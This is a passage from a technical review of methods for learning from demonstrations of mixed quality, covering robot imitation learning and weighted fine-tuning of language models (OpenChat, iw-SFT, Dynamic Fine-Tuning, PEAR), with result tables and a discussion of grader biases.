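| Tasks | BC on the expert set | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moving bodies | 2 | 37 | 38 | 56 |
| Three mazes | 1 | 7 | 7 | 59 |
| Four tasks for a simulated hand | 12 | 13 | 9 | 45 |
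| Three robomimic tasks from images | 21 | 27 | 27 | 56 |

ILID was best on 20 of 21 tasks. Its largest gain was in the mazes, where a policy can join pieces of different trajectories to reach the expert's route. The exception was Hopper, where ILID scored 68.9 and DWBC scored 78.3. This could be because a body that has started to fall may be unable to return to the expert's states.

The ablations support the selection rule. Using the whole pool instead of the selected steps reduced performance, as did removing the density-ratio weights. Without the zero in expert states, training became unstable. Performance rose with K and then levelled off. However, the rule accepts all K steps before an expert state, including any pointless detour, and it selects nothing if no other demonstrator reaches the expert's states.

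### Replacing the number with a description

A more radical objection to every method so far is that a single score doesn't show how to correct an action. Two attempts at pushing a block may both deserve a score of 0.3, one because the robot went to the wrong block and the other because it pushed in the wrong direction, yet they need different corrections. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, therefore label each state-action pair with a short text describing the stage of the task, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change.

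A small language model learns to predict these texts from the state and the action, using all the data, and then stays fixed. The policy trains on the expert data with the usual imitation loss plus a second one:

language loss = max(0, loss of the expert's text given the policy's action − loss of the same text given the expert's action)

If the policy's action makes the expert's description less likely, the gradient passes back through the language model and changes the action. The poor demonstrations serve only to train the language model to recognize mistakes. They never enter the imitation loss, so this is neither filtering nor weighting.

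Yang and colleagues built two versions that compress the text, one into a single reward and one into three categories for stage, quality and movement. All versions start from the same information, which makes the comparison a fair test of the argument. These are the average success rates over eight simulated tasks:

| Second loss | Simple network | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 79% |
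| Single reward | 73% | 78% |
| Three categories | 74% | 79% |
| Text | 79% | 83% |

A single number added almost nothing, as expected from the argument. The evidence that text works better than categories is weaker. For the simple network, more than half of the five-point difference comes from one task, hammering a nail, where training with categories did worse than training without a second loss. In another test, the researchers mixed so much other data into the expert set that only 23% of it came from the expert. On a task of sweeping a block sideways, categories then scored 88.7%, text 72.0% and plain BC 53.3%.

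The same experiments also test ILID independently. It averaged 75%, only three points above BC on the expert data, a much smaller lead than in the original ILID tests. BC already did well on these tasks, so there was less to gain. ILID still beat the text-based method with a simple network on sweeping (92.4% against 90.0%) and on moving a ball with a simulated hand (80.8% against 71.2%).

The main limit is that the texts come from rules the researchers wrote for each task, which turn quantities such as the distance to an object into phrases. Writing down how each movement should change requires a lot of knowledge about the task, and the competing methods received no such help. When the general-purpose model o4-mini wrote the texts instead, success on a box-closing task fell from 80.4% to 55.2%, about the same as with correctly formatted texts assigned to the wrong actions. Its advice on movement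 matched the hand-written rules in only 19% of cases. Using a larger language model to predict the texts made up the loss with the diffusion policy but not with the simple network.

Another way to keep the information in bad actions is to give the policy a quality label as an input, as π0.7 does with human scores. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, apply this to the runs a robot accumulates in ordinary use. They argue that filtering and weighting both leave the evidence in failures largely unused. A critic, trained on successes and failures, scores each chunk of actions. The top 40% of chunks get the label 1, the bottom 40% get 0, and the middle 20%, where the critic's estimates are ambiguous, get no label. All human demonstrations get 1. In use, the policy always receives a 1, proposes several chunks, and carries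 out the one the critic scores highest.

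## Quality-weighted fine-tuning of language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning (BC) applied to language models. A model already trained to predict general text is trained further on example answers written by people or by a stronger model. The state is the question and the answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the demonstrated token probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, as in other uses of BC.

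Fine-tuning a language model differs from training the robot policies in two ways that affect weighting. The language model starts with a strong prior over the next token, whereas most of the robot policies started with none. The same state also rarely occurs twice, since almost any text of a few dozen tokens is unique. Confidence therefore can't be estimated by counting how often good and bad writers choose each token in a given state, and has to come from the source of an answer, a grader or the model's own predictions.

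*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts weights on answers and weights on tokens into one objective:

minimise over π: mean over answers of u · (sum over tokens of w · (−log p))

Here u is the weight of a whole answer and w is the weight of a single token. If weights are set per source, all answers from a source share the same u. Even if every weight is 1, longer answers count more, because an answer of 1,000 tokens adds ten times as many terms to the loss as one of 100. Slow demonstrations got more weight in robomimic's training code for the same reason.

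### A weight per source: OpenChat

In 2023, several open chat models learned from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT had shared online. About 6,000 of its 70,000 conversations came from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all of them, weighting GPT-4's conversations by 1 and GPT-3.5's by 0.1. It also labelled each conversation with its source. In use, the model always received the GPT-4 label, much as π0.7 always receives a quality score of 5.

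The table gives the average win rate on three chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges the answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training data and method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations, equal weights, no label | 52.7% |
| All conversations, weights 1 and 0.1, no label | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| All conversations, equal weights, source label | 74.0% |
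| All conversations, weights 1 and 0.1, source label | 77.3% |

Without the label, weighting helped less than dropping the GPT-3.5 conversations. Even at a weight of 0.1, those 64,000 conversations made up 52% of the total weight. The label helped far more than weighting or dropping, because the model could learn from the weaker conversations without having to imitate them later.

The paper derives its weights much as WGAIL does. For answers y from source c, the best policy is proportional to π_c(y) · exp(reward/β), where π_c is the behaviour of that source. Because every answer from a source has the same reward and the source label is part of the input, the exponential factor is constant for each label. It cancels when the policy is normalised, so the best policy is π_c. The weights then affect only how closely the network fits each source, which may be why they added just 3.3 points.

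Weights of this kind are still used when a dataset mixes types of example. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to correct or retract hallucinated claims, with the loss on retractions multiplied by 0.65 to keep the two behaviours in balance. The fine-tuned model improved on the original, but in one of two test settings it remained more than 15 percentage points behind a version trained by reinforcement learning. That comparison is between training methods, so it provides little evidence about the choice of 0.65.

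### Filtering answers by a model's grade

*AlpaGasus* (2023) is an early, simple filter for single answers. It uses ChatGPT to score, from 0 to 5, every example in the training data of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written answers. It then trains on the examples that score above a threshold, using Alpaca's original script. The aim was to avoid the cost of having people select the data. In the objective above, u is 1 for examples whose ChatGPT score is above the threshold and 0 for the rest.

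### Why filtered fine-tuning is almost reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from such a filtered dataset and ask what training on it optimises. Let π_ref be the policy that wrote the unfiltered answers, and let the reward R be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Let P be the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. The argument has three steps:

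1. The model's expected reward equals the mean of (P/π_ref) · R over the unfiltered answers.
2. For any positive x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Setting x = P/π_ref shows that the expected reward is at least the mean of R · log P, plus a constant.
3. Bad answers have R = 0 and drop out. What remains is the SFT objective on the filtered answers.

SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact only at x = 1, when the model still behaves like π_ref. It loosens as training moves the model away from π_ref. At x = 10, for example, 1 + log x is only 3.3.

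Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by weighting each answer by q/π_ref, where q is the probability that a slightly older copy of the model assigns to the answer. In their two-lever example, the right lever always succeeds, the left succeeds half the time, and the recorded player pulls each equally often. Keeping only the successes leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones, so SFT learns to pull right 67% of the time. Refitting the policy in rounds with the weights raises this to 80%, then 89%, then 94%.

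BCND would produce the same numbers, since a uniform π_ref makes the weights proportional to the old policy's probabilities. The two methods give different results when the recorded player has a bad habit. Suppose the player pulls the left lever 90% of the time. Right pulls are now only 18% of the successes, and BCND would drive that share towards zero. Dividing by π_ref cancels the player's habit, so each round multiplies a lever's probability by its success rate, and the share of right pulls grows from 18% to 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. Exact importance weights therefore do not require good behaviour to be the most common.

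They need an accurate π_ref, but the language-model experiment did not have one. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning traces, which they describe as coming from Google's Gemini Flash. Gemini's probabilities were not available, so they used the starting model as π_ref. Every weight is therefore 1 at first, and an answer's weight rises, up to a cap, if training makes the answer more likely. The weights measure how readily the model learns an answer and do not correct for how likely the source was to produce it.

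On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, iw-SFT solved 20 (66.7%) and plain SFT on the same traces solved 17 (56.7%). The standard error of this 10-point difference is about 13 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and plain SFT scored 60.6%. Their scores on MATH 500 were nearly equal.

In robot-control tests from the same paper, quality scores improved performance more than importance weights did. In a simulated kitchen, sampling better demonstrations more often raised the task score from 45.6 to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8.

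### A weight per token: Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, weight single tokens, with nothing but the model's own predictions. They begin by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over answers sampled from the model. In this form, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly, and the gradient carries a factor of one over the answer's probability. That factor becomes enormous for answers the model finds unlikely. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying the loss on each token by p:

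loss on a token = −[p] · log p

The brackets mean that training treats this p as a constant. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so multiplying by the bracketed p cancels the division, and DFT maximises p where SFT maximises log p.

The argument explains the method but doesn't prove that SFT was flawed. The factor of one over the probability makes an average over the model's own samples equal to an average over the data. Removing it changes the goal of training from matching the data to putting as much probability as possible on the demonstrated tokens.

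SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability p, in proportion to 1 − p. DFT multiplies this increase by p.

| Probability p of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT, 1 − p | Push under DFT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

SFT changes the model most on tokens to which it assigns low probability, whereas DFT changes it most on tokens with probability near 0.5. Under DFT, a token with probability 0.01 changes the model no more than one with probability 0.99.

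The difference adds up over training. If only two tokens are possible and the model trains on one of them with the same small learning rate under both methods, raising that token's probability from 1% to 50% takes 19 times as many steps under DFT as under SFT. Raising it from 90% to 99% takes only 3% more steps. The delay for unlikely tokens protects the model when the token is a mistake in the data, but it is just as long when the token is a fact the model did not know, because the weight depends only on p.

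Wu and colleagues compare DFT to BCND, but DFT recomputes its weights at every step, whereas BCND does so once per round. When similar contexts recur with conflicting continuations, DFT shares BCND's majority assumption, because maximising the average p means putting all the probability on the most common continuation.

They also tried weighting whole answers by their probability, which barely changed the model because an answer's probability shrinks as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token answer gets about 38,000 times the weight of a 300-token one.

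### The maths results and a replication

The main tests measured the average accuracy of five models on five maths benchmarks after fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of maths problems. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on four of the models, with an objective essentially equivalent to DFT. They also tested a hard filter, which uses the ordinary loss but ignores every token with a probability below 0.2.

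| Model | SFT, first study | DFT, first study | SFT, replication | DFT objective, replication | Hard filter, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 4.7 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.8 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.0 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

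The gains replicate closely. The hard filter achieves nearly the same gains, so the benefit comes from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from weighting the others precisely. Filters also did as well as graded weights in several of the robot studies.

Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. These tokens reflect differences in phrasing between writers rather than mathematical errors, so DFT seems to work by training the model less on those differences, not by rejecting bad data.

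Another part of the gain may come from how the researchers sampled answers in the tests. They used a temperature of 1.0, so the model picked each token at random according to its probabilities. Over a long solution, a model that spreads its probability widely will eventually pick a bad token. DFT concentrates the probability, which reduces these errors even if the model has learned no more mathematics.

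A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer each question four times and kept the answers with the correct result, about 140,000 in all. Plain SFT on these answers scored 24.0, and DFT scored 35.4. The filter had already removed the wrong answers, and the rest were in the model's own style, so few poor answers were left to down-weight. DFT even beat the 32.0 scored by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the rest.

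DFT also improved code generation. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.2% of the HumanEval programming problems before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT. The training data contained only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a rated collection, so this test combined filtering answers with weighting tokens.

### When the right token is an unlikely one

DFT works poorly when the training data contain information new to the model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and they recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

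Li and colleagues turn this into a test that can be run before training, which measures the average probability the model gives to the training tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, the average was 0.81, and DFT's objective performed clearly better than SFT's. On medical reasoning it was about 0.50, and the two objectives performed practically equally. On puzzles about letters drawn with text characters it was about 0.01, and plain SFT performed better. They also describe a family of losses, (1 − pᵏ)/k, for a token with probability p, that runs from SFT at k near 0 to DFT at k = 1 and beyond. The gradient on the token's logit has size pᵏ(1 − p), so a larger k means trusting the model more relative to the data.

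An average over a dataset cannot determine how to weight individual tokens, because a dataset on which the model mostly does well may still contain the few facts it most needs to learn. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes more generally that a low probability can mean two different things, and that a weight can reduce how strongly training pushes the model towards a token but cannot reverse the direction.

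Some successors also use the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is confident, but they use it in opposite ways. EAFT reduces the weight of a demonstrated token if the model confidently predicted a different one. RankTuner, described in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, raises the weight of these same tokens, which have low probability and low entropy. The prediction alone cannot show whether the data are wrong, in which case EAFT's rule is right, or the model is wrong, in which case RankTuner's is.

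### Weights that feed on themselves

DFT computes its weights from the model being trained, so an early preference strengthens itself. *PriFT* (2026) tracked the token probabilities in an example through training. Under DFT, many that started high rose rapidly to nearly 1, and many that started low stayed near 0. Ordinary SFT did not polarise them this way.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that changing weights keep sharpening the model's distribution, whereas weights from a frozen copy lead to a fixed target that depends on both the data and that copy. In the one-state example, the right action, A, has 44% of the samples and B has 56%. If a frozen model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the weighted ratio of A to B is 0.44 × 0.8 to 0.56 × 0.2, and training settles at 76% for A. If the model starts at the same 80% under DFT's changing weights, B's majority in the data slowly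 drives A's probability towards zero. A frozen copy preserves the model's errors as well as its knowledge.

The method in the same paper therefore gives the frozen copy extra information available only in training, such as the correct outcome. A token gains weight if it helps predict that outcome. This brings in evidence from outside the model, which self-weighting otherwise lacks. The method outperformed SFT and other token-weighting methods in both maths and code.

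*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) places DFT within Qin and Springenberg's framework as a particular choice of q, which gives a tighter bound on the reward than SFT does. However, the model drifts steadily during DFT training because nothing constrains it. The paper adds a KL divergence penalty to prevent this, and reports better results than both SFT and DFT on maths, medicine and code.

Direct comparisons between the methods have given mixed results. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, DFT scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than iw-SFT on four of five models and 2.5 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that iw-SFT behaved much like its own method during training but had worse final results.

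All these weights control only how strongly the model imitates the demonstrated token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) points out that they don't specify where the remaining probability should go. If a token should have a confidence of 0.6, for example, its weight doesn't indicate which alternatives should share the other 0.4.

### Graders' biases as errors in the confidence

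A language model's grade is a confidence score that contains errors. As with human raters, the most harmful errors are consistent ones, such as a preference for long answers, a particular style, or text like the grader's own.

Suppose a dataset has 300 good answers and 700 bad ones, and half of each group is long. One grader passes 80% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. A second grader has the same pass rates, except that it passes 40% of the long bad answers.

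| Answers | In the data | Kept by the unbiased grader | Kept by the grader that prefers length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Bad and short | 350 | 35 | 35 |
| Bad and long | 350 | 35 | 140 |
| Share of good answers | 30% | 77% | 58% |
| Share of long answers | 50% | 50% | 63% |

Filtering with the biased grader still nearly doubles the share of good answers, so the filter appears to work. But it also trains the model to write long answers, even though length is unrelated to quality here.

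Checking a sample of the kept answers by hand would reveal the problem, because 46% of the long answers are good, compared with 77% of the short ones. Weighting each answer by the percentage for its length group brings the long answers back to half of the total weight and raises the good answers' share from 58% to 62%, but this method corrects only biases that someone has thought to check for.

Self-preference is harder to notice, because the same model often grades the data and judges the result. In the OpenChat study, GPT-4 generated the conversations that counted as expert data, and it rated samples of them higher than samples from the other source. It was also the judge on two of the three benchmarks. A bias toward its own style would raise both the data ratings and the benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges to guard against this. AGIEval provides better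 evidence that the model improved, because it consists of multiple-choice exam questions with fixed answers. The OpenChat model was the only fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model in the comparison to beat its base model on that benchmark.

DFT is an extreme case of self-preference, since it weights each token by the probability the model assigns to it. The low-probability commas and connecting words show that these weights partly reflect style. Weights based on the probability of a whole answer also favour short answers very heavily, as the factor of 38,000 illustrates.

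When an answer's result can be checked, a program can replace the grader. This removes any bias toward particular lengths or styles, but a solution can still reach the right number by faulty steps. If each answer has a single weight, those steps receive full weight too.

### Does weighting survive reinforcement learning?

Developers of reasoning models usually follow SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The model's final accuracy is therefore what matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a wide range of losses, including several that favour or drop unlikely tokens. They then gave all the models the same GRPO training, which changed the ranking considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best loss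 before GRPO was the ordinary one with a hard cut-off that ignores unlikely tokens, the kind of filter that had done so well in the maths replication. After GRPO, it was the worst, below plain SFT.

One possible reason is that GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question, and a sharpened model's answers vary less. If each answer is correct with probability s and the group has g answers, the expected variance of the rewards is s(1 − s)(g − 1)/g. With eight answers, it is 0.22 when s is 0.5 and 0.009 when s is 0.99. If the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong, the variance is zero.

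*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) observed this after long fine-tuning. The entropy of the model's predictions was 0.227 with one pass over the data and 0.120 with 5.8 passes. GRPO then widened the gap between the two models. The entropy of their most certain tokens differed by a factor of 4.3 at step 10 and 12.3 at step 400. The study varied the length of SFT, not the weights on training examples, but weights that sharpen the model carry the same risk.

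Zhang and colleagues propose weights designed for what comes afterwards. Their method, PEAR, weights each token by how plausible the rest of the recorded answer is for the model, compared with the teacher that wrote it:

w at token t = γ^(T − t) · product over later tokens of (model's probability / teacher's probability)

T is the length of the answer and γ is 0.999. If the teacher usually follows a certain opening with a step that the model would almost never take, teaching the model that opening would lead it to a point where it cannot continue, so the opening gets a low weight. TAILO also judged a step by what came after it. Products over long answers vary greatly, so the researchers clip the weights, but the largest can still be about three million times the smallest.

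The table shows average accuracy on maths benchmarks after GRPO, for four sizes of Qwen3. The training data were about 100,000 answers from Qwen3-8B, checked against the final result.

| Model size | Plain SFT | Weight from the token's own probability ratio | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| 4 billion | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| 8 billion | 36% | 30% | 41% |

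Weights based only on the current token made the final result worse for three of the four sizes. PEAR improved all four, and its final results were also better than DFT's on three competition benchmarks and on the logic puzzles. Since the answers had already passed a check, these weights measure how well an answer suits the model being trained, rather than its quality. On the puzzles, replacing half of the data with failed answers and training the model away from them improved the results further.

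Data quality may matter surprisingly little at this stage. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted worked solutions to grade-school maths problems by inserting typical errors, such as a wrong operator or a skipped step, and carrying each error through to the final answer. In other versions they corrupted only the reasoning or only the answer. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data and then ran GRPO with the correct problems. A question counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.

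| Fine-tuning data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

Even the worst of the 361 versions ended only 1.8 points below the correct solutions. The last row suggests that SFT mainly has to teach the layout of an answer, which the model needs before GRPO can reward anything. But eight equally short examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason wrong sums should work better, so chance may account for part of the 69.3%.

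For this model and these problems, even confidence weights that identified every corrupted solution would have barely improved the final result. That outcome was more likely here because GRPO ran for 40,000 steps on problems whose answers are single numbers. PEAR improved results under a fixed training budget, on harder problems with much longer answers. Reinforcement learning can repair bad demonstrations only if its reward is more reliable than the demonstrations. If the reward comes from a language model that prefers long answers, training will reinforce the bias that the weights were meant to remove.
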